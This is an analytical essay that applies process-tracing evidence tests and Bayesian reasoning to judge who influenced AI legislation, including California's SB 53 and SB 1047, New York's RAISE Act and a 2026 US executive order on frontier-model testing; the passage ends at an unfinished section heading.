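The sponsors had a good reason to credit the report even if it was not their main source, so their praise is weaker evidence than it might seem. Newsom had rejected the previous bill for lacking an empirical basis and had then chosen the experts himself, so vetoing a bill that appeared to carry out their advice would be awkward. Suppose there was a 95% chance that the sponsors would praise the report if it was the main source of the July provisions, and a 70% chance if it was not. Their praise would then raise the probability that it was the main source from 30% to only 37%.

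In the letter, the sponsors also matched the report to the bill clause by clause, and identified one sentence in the report as "the basis for" a particular numbered subparagraph. This detail is smaller but more useful. Someone could work it out by comparing the two documents, but we would also expect it from people who had taken part in the drafting.

### Where the definitions came from

The definition of a regulated model or developer is the easiest part of these laws to compare. The 2023 executive order covered models whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The July 2024 version of SB 1047, as quoted by the law firm Orrick (2024), used the same words and then required that the training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 also uses them.

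| Text | Operations | Money | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | More than 10^26 | None | Proposals from that year |
| SB 1047, July 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training costs over $100 million | US order |
| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | More than 10^26 | Training costs over $100 million | SB 1047 |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 | None | US order and SB 1047 |
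| SB 53 with the committee's July amendments | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $100 million | Anthropic's proposal |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | SB 53 in July |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | SB 53 as signed |

The phrase "integer or floating-point" makes the borrowing plain. Most people who discuss compute thresholds mention only floating-point operations, as the EU's AI Act does, but the drafters of the US order added integers. A Californian drafter working independently would probably not have written the same phrase. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, also noted in 2024 that SB 1047 drew on concepts from the order.

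The matching wording barely supports the claim that the sponsors supplied the definition in SB 1047. The sponsors would very likely have copied the order's definition, because it was the leading American precedent and already had federal approval, but so would Wiener's staff or the lawyers who draft bills for the legislature. If the chance of a match is 95% when the sponsors supplied the definition and 90% when they did not, finding a match raises a 30% belief in the claim to 31%. The claim passes this hoop test, but so would the same claim about anyone else who worked on the bill.

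The sponsors may still have affected California law by bringing the definition from Washington to Sacramento, if nobody else would have done so. But the evidence would have to be a draft or an email, since the text would look the same whoever brought it.

Additions to a borrowed text are more informative than the borrowed part. The $100 million cost test was not in the US order, so its appearance alongside the 10^26 threshold in New York's RAISE Act is good evidence that the New York drafters worked from SB 1047. The New York bill also covered models made by distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. A group that could show it had proposed the distillation clause could claim influence on a provision that did not come from California, although legislators replaced the definition with California's in 2026.

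SB 1047 had set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents before New York did, so New York advocates probably did not invent it. They may have kept it in the law, instead of California's 15 days, when legislators were rewriting the rest to resemble SB 53. New York also has no equivalent of California's listings of outside sponsors, because a bill's sponsor in New York is a legislator. An outside group could therefore do the same work in Albany as in Sacramento and leave less evidence of it.

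Even a shared mistake would be weak evidence that committee staff had copied from a sponsor's briefing paper. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, contains the same "per second" mistake about the threshold as the KSL article, so the mistake is evidently common enough for two people to make independently.

### The revenue test

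The revenue test's history is better documented than the compute threshold's, and the test can be traced to companies. On 7 July 2025 Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million. The version of SB 53 dated the next day had no revenue test. At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener accepted an amendment that added one, set at $100 million, and the Assembly committee's staff noted that Anthropic had recently referred to that figure.

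The dates and the staff's remark make it likely that the committee adopted Anthropic's $100 million figure. The matching number is weak evidence by itself, because it is round and SB 1047 had already used it for training costs. Whether Anthropic changed the outcome is less certain, because the committee wanted to spare small startups and could have chosen a similar figure without Anthropic.

In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill in response to the opposition. One was a fivefold increase in the revenue threshold, to $500 million. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet, though the list does not show which of them asked for which change. New York adopted the higher threshold in 2026. New York's current threshold is therefore partly the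 result of business groups lobbying in California, which someone comparing only the New York drafts would have missed.

### Did the working group write SB 53?

The rival to the sponsors' claim is that the governor's working group shaped SB 53. Law firms have described the bill this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), for example, says the bill adopts "key elements" of the group's report. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June, three weeks before Wiener expanded the bill.

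The claim fails on timing for two parts of SB 53. Wiener had introduced the bill before the draft report appeared, and the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster both had predecessors in SB 1047. The idea that developers should write safety protocols and publish redacted versions also came from SB 1047. The working group did not originate these ideas, though it may have helped them survive.

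For other parts, the evidence is close to a smoking gun. In a passage on testing before release, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the public should know how much time and access outside testers had, whether they were independent, and whether the developer restricted what they could disclose. The July bill required developers to publish the same details in the same order. The report also gave three considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The July bill required the state's attorney general to weigh nearly the same three, in the same order, when updating the definition of a large developer. Drafters who had not read the report would be unlikely to produce both passages.

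New York's bill, which also drew on SB 1047, offers a rough comparison. The Assembly committee's staff noted that it didn't require a transparency report for each new model or let an official change the definition of a large developer. SB 53 did both, as the working group had recommended. This is some evidence that the working group had an effect, although the power to update the definition is weaker evidence because, by the staff's account, SB 1047 would have created a board that could adopt regulations on which models the law covered.

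Other parts of the bill match the report poorly. The working group advised against setting thresholds by training compute alone, but the July bill did so. The group was also wary of thresholds based on general facts about a company, such as its number of employees, because a small firm can build a risky model and a huge firm may only be experimenting with AI. The committee still added the revenue test, citing the group's doubts about compute. The group favoured third-party assessment, which the July bill did not require. The committee added annual audits from 2030, but legislators later removed them.

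Amendments also narrowed some of the clearest matches before the bill became law. The details about outside testers became a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the attorney general lost the power to update the definition. The state's Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature instead.

The working group's ideas clearly entered the July bill, and some of them reached the law. The sponsors may also have had influence, since Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill and someone had to turn their principles into clauses. If the sponsors did that work, their influence would also produce a match between the report and the bill. There is good evidence that the working group shaped parts of SB 53, but not that it did so *instead of* the sponsors.

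### One set of comments, before and after

Advocates could also have influenced SB 53 indirectly, by changing the working group's report. The group invited comments on its draft. Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, wrote theirs in a personal capacity on 8 April and published them as *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025). The influence of these comments is unusually easy to test because they quote passages from the draft and propose replacement wording.

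The table follows eight of their requests. The last column relies on the working group's summary of the feedback, which leaves out names.

| Request | Already in the draft? | Final report | Did others ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress that thresholds need updating | Yes | More emphasis | Yes, many |
| Explain how to update them, with regular reviews and a suitable agency in charge | No | Not added | Not recorded |
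| Add four considerations for choosing a threshold | No, it had three others | The same three | Not recorded |
| Stop linking whistleblower protection to breaches of company policy | No, it made the link | Link remains | Not recorded |
| Mention California's existing whistleblower law | No | Not added | Some raised existing protections in general |
| Recommend a hotline or office for whistleblowers | Only a general point about clear procedures | Not added | Not recorded |
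| Say that insurance needs legal liability behind it | No, it mentioned only insurance | Same wording as the draft | Not recorded |
| Warn against shielding AI companies from lawsuits | No | Says that its proposed "safe harbor" is for outside researchers, without the warning | Not recorded |

Six of the eight requests failed, and the failures are informative because the requests were specific. The working group still listed three considerations for choosing a threshold, although the commenters had asked for seven, and it did not change the sentence about insurance.

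The March draft already covered some of what the institute requested about updating. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025) quotes that draft as telling policymakers to create ways "to adapt thresholds over time". The working group later strengthened this part of the report, but it also recorded that many commenters had stressed the point. The institute's staff may have contributed to the change, but nothing suggests that the group would have left the passage unchanged without them.

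Anyone who compared the comments only with the final report, and not with the draft, would badly overestimate the comments' influence. The commenters' proposed wording on whistleblower procedures shares a run of 36 words with the final report, but they had taken those words from a sentence in the draft. They added two sentences about a hotline, which the working group left out.

Some smaller additions are the best evidence that the working group used the institute's comments. The group said that its revised section on thresholds now mentioned distillation, more efficient algorithms and the difficulty of regulating models derived from other models. The commenters had raised all three, but these were common topics in the spring of 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model. The group also received more than 60 submissions. The digital rights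 organisation Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), for example, also published comments on the draft. If the three additions had a 60% chance of appearing when the group used the institute's comments and a 40% chance when it did not, they would raise the probability that it used them from 30% to 39%.

The comments also match SB 53 where they do not match the report. The July bill provided for yearly updates to its definition, with a named official, a list of criteria, consultation and a limit on how far the official could extend the law. The institute's staff had recommended all of these. The recommendations could have reached Wiener's office directly, or his staff could have adapted the updating powers in SB 1047. Weil and colleagues wrote that the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation, but this conflicts with the Assembly staff's description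 of the board's powers.

The whistleblower section contains a second match. Weil and colleagues had suggested protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In July, SB 53 instead protected reports of a "catastrophic risk". By September, it required a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The bill had moved towards the commenters' wording, but they had borrowed the phrase from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, and Illinois law uses it too. The change also made protection harder to obtain, so opponents of the bill had as much reason to suggest it as the institute's staff did. The match is therefore weak evidence of who suggested the wording.

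### Grading the sponsors

Contact is certain. The sponsors appear in the official record from the spring of 2025 onwards, and two of them testified beside the author.

SB 53's three sponsors very likely contributed text to the bill. They are listed as its source at every stage, which would be unlikely if they had contributed none, and their letter shows close knowledge of how the clauses related to the report. The evidence that they contributed any particular clause is much weaker, and it is weakest for the compute threshold, which anyone could have copied from the US order or SB 1047.

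The sponsors' influence is plausible but unproven. Their best claim may be that they helped to keep a frontier AI bill alive in the year after the veto. But some bill might well have passed without these three groups, since Wiener was himself committed to the subject and Newsom had written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted". The evidence of influence is stronger for their opponents, because committee staff gave the opponents' concerns as the reason for the September cuts. The provisions that legislators removed included the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, which the sponsors had praised in their letter.

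The veto of SB 1047 shows that the bill's sponsors could not get the governor to accept what they wanted in 2024, and it rules out any claim that the bill changed the law that year. It is almost no evidence of who wrote the bill, since a governor can veto a text whether advocates or legislative staff drafted it.

SB 1047 still influenced legislation after Newsom vetoed it. He had objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The duties and penalties changed more. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Its maximum fine for a first offence was 10% of the training cost, or more than $10 million for a model that cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 has no such ban or shutdown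 requirement, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The sponsors of SB 1047 can fairly say that parts of their bill became law in two states, but what was enacted was much weaker.

The sponsors of SB 1047 might also claim credit for the working group, because Newsom convened it in response to their bill. If the bill would not have existed without them, they helped cause the group's report. But they had not campaigned for a report, and helping to cause it does not mean its contents came from them.

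Earlier drafts of the July amendments could settle much of this, especially with the emails between Wiener's office and the sponsors. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts preliminary drafts and legislators' correspondence, so the absence of these documents from the public record barely counts against the sponsors. The sponsors could release their own copies.

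## Doubly decisive tests: the 2026 US order on frontier models

A doubly decisive test needs evidence that would almost always exist if a claim were true and almost never if it were false. Van Evera's example is film from a bank's security camera, which can prove a suspect guilty or innocent because it shows the robbers' faces. The camera works because it was already running before the robbery and filmed everyone who came in. Policymaking rarely leaves such a record. Meetings and letters are common even when a group had no influence, and policymakers rarely copy a group's mistakes even when it had some.

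Ingo Rohlfing argued in 2014 that the usual reading of the test also confuses uniqueness with contradiction. Evidence is unique to a hypothesis if the rival hypothesis does not predict it. Two hypotheses contradict each other if their predictions cannot both come true. The usual reading assumes that evidence unique to one hypothesis refutes the other, but that follows only if the two contradict each other.

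One of Rohlfing's examples is Daniel Ziblatt's study of how large landowners rigged elections in nineteenth-century Germany. They may have threatened the people who depended on them, or captured the local administrations that ran the elections. Ziblatt found a landowner who headed a local administration and urged pub owners not to let pro-democracy parties meet on their premises. This supports the capture hypothesis, and the threat hypothesis does not predict it. But the same landowner could also have threatened his farm workers, so Ziblatt needed separate evidence to reject the threat hypothesis. Joseph Grieco's study of trade talks, by contrast, tested whether governments want to gain more than other countries or are content with any gain of their own, so evidence for either answer was evidence against the other. Rohlfing went through ten ways of pairing two hypotheses and found that only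 four allow a doubly decisive test.

Even then, the evidence can settle the question only among the explanations the investigator has compared. Take again the question of whether the ten-day deadline came from the Alder Institute's March memo or from the state's data-breach law. The investigator gives each explanation 40% and leaves 20% for anything else, such as a neighbouring state's bill. Then a February draft turns up with the deadline already in it. If such a draft had a 1% chance of existing if Alder's claim were true and a 90% chance if it were false, Alder's claim falls below 1%. The breach law rises to 66% and the other possibilities to 33%. An investigator who had considered only the two named explanations would be 99% sure of the breach law, although the draft does not favour it over the neighbouring state's bill.

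### From the cancelled signing to the signed order

The US order on frontier AI of 2 June 2026 comes closer than most policies to allowing a decisive comparison, because the White House nearly signed an earlier version whose text leaked.

Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April. By early May, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On Tuesday 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed a larger group, including banks and chip companies. The Information reported that under the plan, developers would voluntarily share models with the government up to 90 days before release.

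The next day, the White House invited the leaders of five technology companies to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. It called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). President Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

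WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles with reviving the order, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Officials worked through the weekend of 30 and 31 May and met on Monday 1 June. Trump approved a revised order that night, aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day without a ceremony.

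### Did phone calls stop the May version?

The usual explanation for the cancellation is that technology executives called the president and talked him out of signing. The evidence is much stronger for one caller than for the others.

The caller was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. According to The Decoder's summary of reports in Politico and the Washington Post, three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had signalled that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to object that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff, and a senior White House official said that the call derailed the order.

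The invitations are useful evidence of an effect because they show what the White House expected to happen on Wednesday if nothing intervened. But Trump may have needed little persuading. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that the president "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). His dislike of regulation and Sacks's call may both help explain the delay, since a reluctant president may still sign an order his staff have prepared unless somebody gives him a reason not to. Trump's remark about China matches what Sacks reportedly told him, but it is weak evidence of Sacks's influence because the president often talks about AI in those terms.

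Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions another explanation, that the best-known chief executives could not attend and planned to send subordinates. If that had been the main problem, the White House would probably have rescheduled the ceremony and kept the text. Instead, it changed the text and dropped the ceremony.

The Washington Post and Axios also reported calls between Trump and two chief executives, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were both developing advanced AI. *Who killed Trump's AI order*, a story from the news agency AFP published in The Standard, quotes Musk's denial that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and reports that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Each had a reason to deny an earlier call whether or not it took place, so the denials are weak evidence.

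Here the two accounts contradict each other on whether Musk first spoke to Trump about the subject before or after the decision. A complete log of the president's calls, together with the time of his decision, would be close to a doubly decisive test of whether they spoke beforehand. It would not show that a call changed his mind, nor would it rule out indirect influence. Semafor reported that Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, and a log of the president's calls would not include those conversations.

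### What changed between the two versions

Sacks's call could have affected the final order's text as well as its date. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences between the versions. The government's maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult. Most of the rest of the text is identical.

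The unchanged part includes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, had pushed for this language. They may have done so earlier in the spring, but they cannot have won it by stopping the May version, which already contained it word for word. The same source said that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework while others wanted a mandatory one. The framework was already voluntary in May, so any influence on that point must also have come before the cancellation.

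The shorter window is a better candidate. It addresses the complaint that government review would delay new models, and AFP reports that companies had asked for only 14 days. Axios's source credits Sacks with the reduction to 30 days, while WIRED reports that Trump approved the order once he felt enough of the industry accepted that figure. Sacks and the companies probably both affected the number.

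Technology executives disagreed about the order, however. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting system. After the cancellation, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. A claim that "tech executives" shaped the order needs to specify which ones, because some helped to delay it and others helped to revive it.

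In July the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) claimed that lobbying by Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had led to a "gutted" order. The campaign group is right that the signed version is less demanding of developers, but the rest of the system survived. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war". The best-supported effects of the lobbying are a 12-day delay and a maximum access period that is 60 days shorter.

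### What advocacy and alarm predict

Why the administration wanted an order at all is a separate question. AI safety advocates may have persuaded it, or officials may have feared what Mythos could do to computer systems. To test one explanation against the other, we first have to ask what each cause would have produced by itself.

Wang (2026) defends this approach in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*. Different causes may produce the same kind of outcome, such as an executive order on AI, but they usually give it different features. The investigator can compare those features with what we would expect from each cause, given background assumptions. For the June order, those assumptions are about what safety advocates wanted and what worried the officials.

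| Feature | If advocacy alone produced the order | If alarm at Mythos alone produced it | The signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | At any time, perhaps after a major campaign | Soon after April 2026 | Under discussion by early May, signed on 2 June |
| Risks | Several, such as biological weapons and loss of control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Choosing models | A compute threshold, or tests for several dangers | Tests of hacking ability | A classified test of hacking ability |
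| Force | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Enough access to give defenders a head start | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |

The order's timing fits alarm better than advocacy. Trump had been in office for about 16 months, during which his administration had dismantled most of the previous one's AI safety policy. If advocacy had produced an order at a random point in those months, the chance of it falling within two months of the Mythos preview would be about 2 in 16, or 12.5%. If alarm produced it, the chance might be 70%. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would then be 85% confident in alarm.

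Campaigns also respond to events, so the date is not random, as a defender of the advocacy explanation could point out. But the most visible campaigning came too late to have caused the May draft. In the week of the planned signing, more than 60 conservative figures, including the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, which urged Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. By then officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording of the order. On 22 May, the day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release. The letter and the poll may still have helped to revive the order.

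The order's scope is stronger evidence. It directs agencies to defend government networks, sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. Its section on frontier models covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". Advocates worried about AI in general would probably have included biological weapons. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*, an article sympathetic to their cause, predicts that the government will soon need a similar system for biological risks.

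Still, practical advocates might have asked only for what frightened officials would accept. Sacks suspected something similar and complained on his podcast in May that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to create permanent new machinery in Washington. A cyber-only order would be surprising if advocacy alone had produced it, but it would not be nearly impossible.

The lack of a compute threshold would count heavily against a group that claimed to have won one in this order. It is weaker evidence against the influence of safety advocates in general, because they also support direct tests of what models can do, which is what the institute's poll asked about. The secrecy of the benchmark is easier to explain by the concerns of national security agencies. A third possible explanation is a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should test models,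 which the Washington Post described, according to Kahn's summary. If the intelligence agencies won, we would expect the National Security Agency to run the benchmark, whoever had first asked for an order.

The voluntary framework also counts against the advocates' claim, at least for those who signed the open letter. They wanted the government to approve models before release, and the order states that it creates no such requirement. But opponents in the White House could have weakened a proposal that began with advocates, so the advocates may have had influence even though they did not get all they wanted.

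### What people said about the causes

Many reports link the order to Mythos. AFP said concerns about the model had "triggered" it, and Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) said the release had inspired the May version "in part". These accounts may share sources, so the administration's own conduct is better evidence. In early March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, in effect blacklisting it. By early May, according to Axios, the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around that designation and use the company's new models. Officials had a reason to reverse course if they thought Mythos had changed the security situation.

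Transformer also credits the models' abilities more than anybody's lobbying. Its account is slightly more persuasive because the outlet is sympathetic to safety advocates and might be expected to credit them. But the article's main argument is that powerful models force governments to regulate, and treating the order as inevitable supports that argument.

The best-known evidence on the other side is a remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Axios attributed it to an unnamed source, who also said that Sacks "hated" the order. The Decoder attributed it to a government official, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed it to Sacks himself. All three seem to describe the same remark. Whoever made it was arguing against the order, and calling a proposal the work of "doomers" is a way to discredit it. Taken literally, the remark only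 describes what advocates wanted, which is not evidence that they got officials to act.

### When both explanations are true

The table tests advocacy *alone* against alarm *alone*. Because alarm and advocacy can both be true, it cannot be a doubly decisive test between them. We can treat the combinations as separate hypotheses, as Bennett and colleagues recommend.

Suppose an investigator at first thinks there is a 20% chance that advocacy alone produced the order, 30% that alarm alone did, 30% that alarm led officials to use a response that advocates had prepared, and 20% that neither mattered. The investigator treats the order's timing, scope and choice of benchmark as one piece of evidence because they are partly linked, since an order about hacking would naturally use a test of hacking. This evidence might have had a 2% chance of appearing if advocacy alone produced the order, 40% if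 alarm alone did, 35% if the two combined, and 5% if neither mattered.

On these figures, the evidence is close to decisive about whether Mythos mattered but is almost no help in judging whether advocates did. The probability that advocacy alone explains the order falls from 20% to 2%, and the probability that alarm played a part, alone or in combination, rises from 60% to 94%. But the probability that advocacy played a part falls only from 50% to 46%, because the order's features are almost as likely under the combination as under alarm alone.

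The combination is worth taking seriously because alarm does not explain everything in the order. A government worried about hacking could have only strengthened its own networks. It could also have kept dealing with each model separately, as it did before the order when, according to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Something else must explain why officials chose a standing system in which developers share models before release.

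At least four earlier arrangements or proposals could have supplied the idea:

- In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, consider the 2026 framework a possible continuation of that approach.
- The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the May draft would have extended these, mainly by adding coordination.
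- Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had published a proposal for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model.
- Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given Mythos to the US government and to a small number of companies whose software supports critical infrastructure, so that they could prepare before others gained similar abilities.

Project Glasswing closely matches one part of the order, which asks developers and the government to choose "trusted partners" that will receive covered models early and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Anthropic was already doing roughly this, and OpenAI had its own "trusted access" programme for GPT-5.5, so officials may have copied this part from the companies. Anthropic also helped to create the alarm by announcing what Mythos could do and withholding it from the public. If that announcement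 counts as safety advocacy, the two explanations overlap, and evidence of alarm cannot be used against advocacy.

Safety groups have a possible claim to influence through the other predecessors. If a group helped to bring about the 2023 promises or the later testing agreements, and officials built the new framework on them, the group indirectly influenced the 2026 order. Officials plausibly did build on the agreements, since the framework closely resembles them. But showing that a group helped to bring about the promises or agreements requires evidence from 2023 and 2024, not from the drafting of the June order. The "kick the tires" proposal is a weaker basis for such a claim. Frazier is a legal scholar and Ball had worked for the administration, so even proof that officials used their proposal would not show that a safety group had influence.

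### The record that would settle it

The closest thing to doubly decisive evidence about this decision would be an options memo, in which staff set out the choices for a senior official and recommend one. It would have to date from before the companies' briefing on 19 May, and preferably from April. A useful memo would compare licensing, voluntary access and network defence, list the source of each proposal, and give reasons for choosing a cyber benchmark and a 90-day window.

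The two remaining explanations would then make conflicting predictions. If officials had used a response prepared by safety advocates, a complete list of sources would include a safety group's paper or an earlier policy that such a group had demonstrably shaped. If advocates had contributed nothing, the list would contain only other sources, such as intelligence assessments, company practices or officials' own ideas. The list must be complete, because the absence of safety groups' work from a partial list would not show that advocates had contributed nothing.

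Suppose the memo would credit advocates 80% of the time if they had supplied the framework and 2% of the time if they had not. An investigator who thought it 46% likely that they had supplied it would raise that to 97% on finding the credit. If the memo gave them no credit, the probability would fall only to 15%, because officials sometimes forget where they got an idea or prefer to cite a more respectable source. Checking the memo for credit would therefore be a very good smoking-gun test but not quite a doubly decisive one.

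Testimony could make the absence of credit more informative. If the investigator could question the memo's writers and the officials who had argued against them, the chance of discovering a real contribution might rise from 80% to 95%. Finding no sign of one would then lower the belief from 46% to 4%. Opponents of the order would be especially valuable witnesses. Sacks had a strong motive to blame it on "doomers", so he would be convincing if he testified that the access plan had come from the intelligence agencies. An advocate who admitted that officials had chosen the plan before hearing from any safety group would be similarly convincing.

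A memo can also mislead if staff wrote it to justify a decision their superiors had already made. Dated drafts and comments from other agencies would help detect this. Several agencies spent weeks negotiating the order, so copies may exist outside the White House. The Commerce Department's file would be a good place to start, because Commerce wanted to keep its lead role in testing and had good reason to record who argued for a different arrangement.

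## Straw-in-the-wind evidence: why most of the record proves little

Investigators rarely see an options memo with a complete list of sources. Advocates and critics usually argue from evidence that is easier to find, such as a meeting, a grant or a line in an annual report. Most of it is straw-in-the-wind, because groups that changed nothing often have it too.

The table grades six common kinds of evidence for a claim of influence. The chances are rough guesses, and the claim starts with a 30% chance of being true.

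| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law agrees with the group's position | 95% | 75% | 35% | An unusual detail that the group proposed first |
| The group met the officials | 90% | 60% | 39% | Drafts from just before and just after the meeting |
| An official document cites the group | 40% | 20% | 46% | A citation beside the provision in an early draft |
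| The group funded or once employed an official | 50% | 40% | 35% | The official's own memos, and what colleagues had planned |
| An official thanks the group | 50% | 30% | 42% | A named provision, and what would have replaced it |
| The group claims credit | 80% | 60% | 36% | A claim specific enough for somebody to refute |

None of the six makes the claim more likely than not.

### Agreement, meetings and citations

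In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI. That April Jeff Alstott of RAND had emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. Brendan Bordelon reported the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023. But Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to license AI developers. Because several prominent people were recommending licences, the senators' agreement with Alstott is weak evidence that he influenced them.

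Alstott's document could still provide much better evidence. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was not yet final. If the senators' framework contained an odd detail from a document that few people had seen, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence.

Meetings have the same weakness, because every side holds them. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google and Nvidia, that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. The Institute for Law & AI, whose comments on California's draft report mostly failed, says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it also briefed congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI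 laws. Critics can point to the Austin trip if Congress overrides the states, and advocates can point to their briefings if it does not, but both sets of meetings would have taken place either way.

A citation is better evidence that officials knew of a group's work, but they may have looked for it after making up their minds. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation about outside influence on AI policy, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). One of its 20 footnotes cites a paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, that warns of a "coming onslaught" of rules on algorithmic fairness. Cruz's staff probably wanted a reference to support his existing opposition to such rules. A bill analysis may cite a safety group's paper for the same reason. The citation would be stronger evidence of influence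 if it appeared in a document written while officials were still comparing options.

### Thanks and claims of credit

Senator Mitt Romney said that Senate testimony in September 2023, including Alstott's, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The remark is good evidence that Romney was listening, but not that he changed a bill, and "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened.

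Thanks are sometimes only a courtesy. When Bordelon asked Senator Martin Heinrich's office about a fellow paid by a foundation worried about catastrophic AI risk, a spokesperson said that the office "benefits from the input of fellows" with varied experience. For a later article, Bordelon asked Senator Sherrod Brown's office about a fellowship partly funded by AI companies. A spokesperson replied that Brown had long "benefitted from working with fellows" of diverse backgrounds. The two offices gave almost the same compliment even though the funders had quite different interests.

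Some organisations are careful about what they claim in their own reports. The Institute for Law & AI says that it briefed staff, contributed to public debate and had someone in a legal advisory role to the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. These are mostly claims of contact, and there is little reason to doubt them. An adviser to the office had a better chance of changing the text than someone who only sent in comments. But *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by Partnership on AI, lists Partnership on AI among nearly 1,000 stakeholders who helped to develop the code. All of them could truthfully say that they took part, though most probably had no effect on any particular sentence.

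The Future of Life Institute makes a broader claim in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), that it "helped shape" the EU's AI Act. The report also describes the institute's opinion articles, press commentary, podcast and grants. A reader can check that these exist, but not whether they changed the law.

*AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, states that advocates "played a crucial role" in the California and New York laws. The guide recommends advocacy as a career, so 80,000 Hours had a reason to emphasise advocates' successes. The guide also admits that several groups may claim partial credit for the same result, and that advocates often cannot know whether they were the reason for it. That admission deserves more weight than the praise because it makes the career less attractive.

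Almost any history of Senate Bill 53 would be compatible with the claim that its sponsors played a "crucial role". They could have written the reporting rules, found votes for rules that somebody else had written, or kept people discussing the subject after the 2024 veto. A statement such as "we sent the senator's office this subsection on 2 June, and no earlier draft had it" would be worth testing because it could be false.

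### The records of a White House hire

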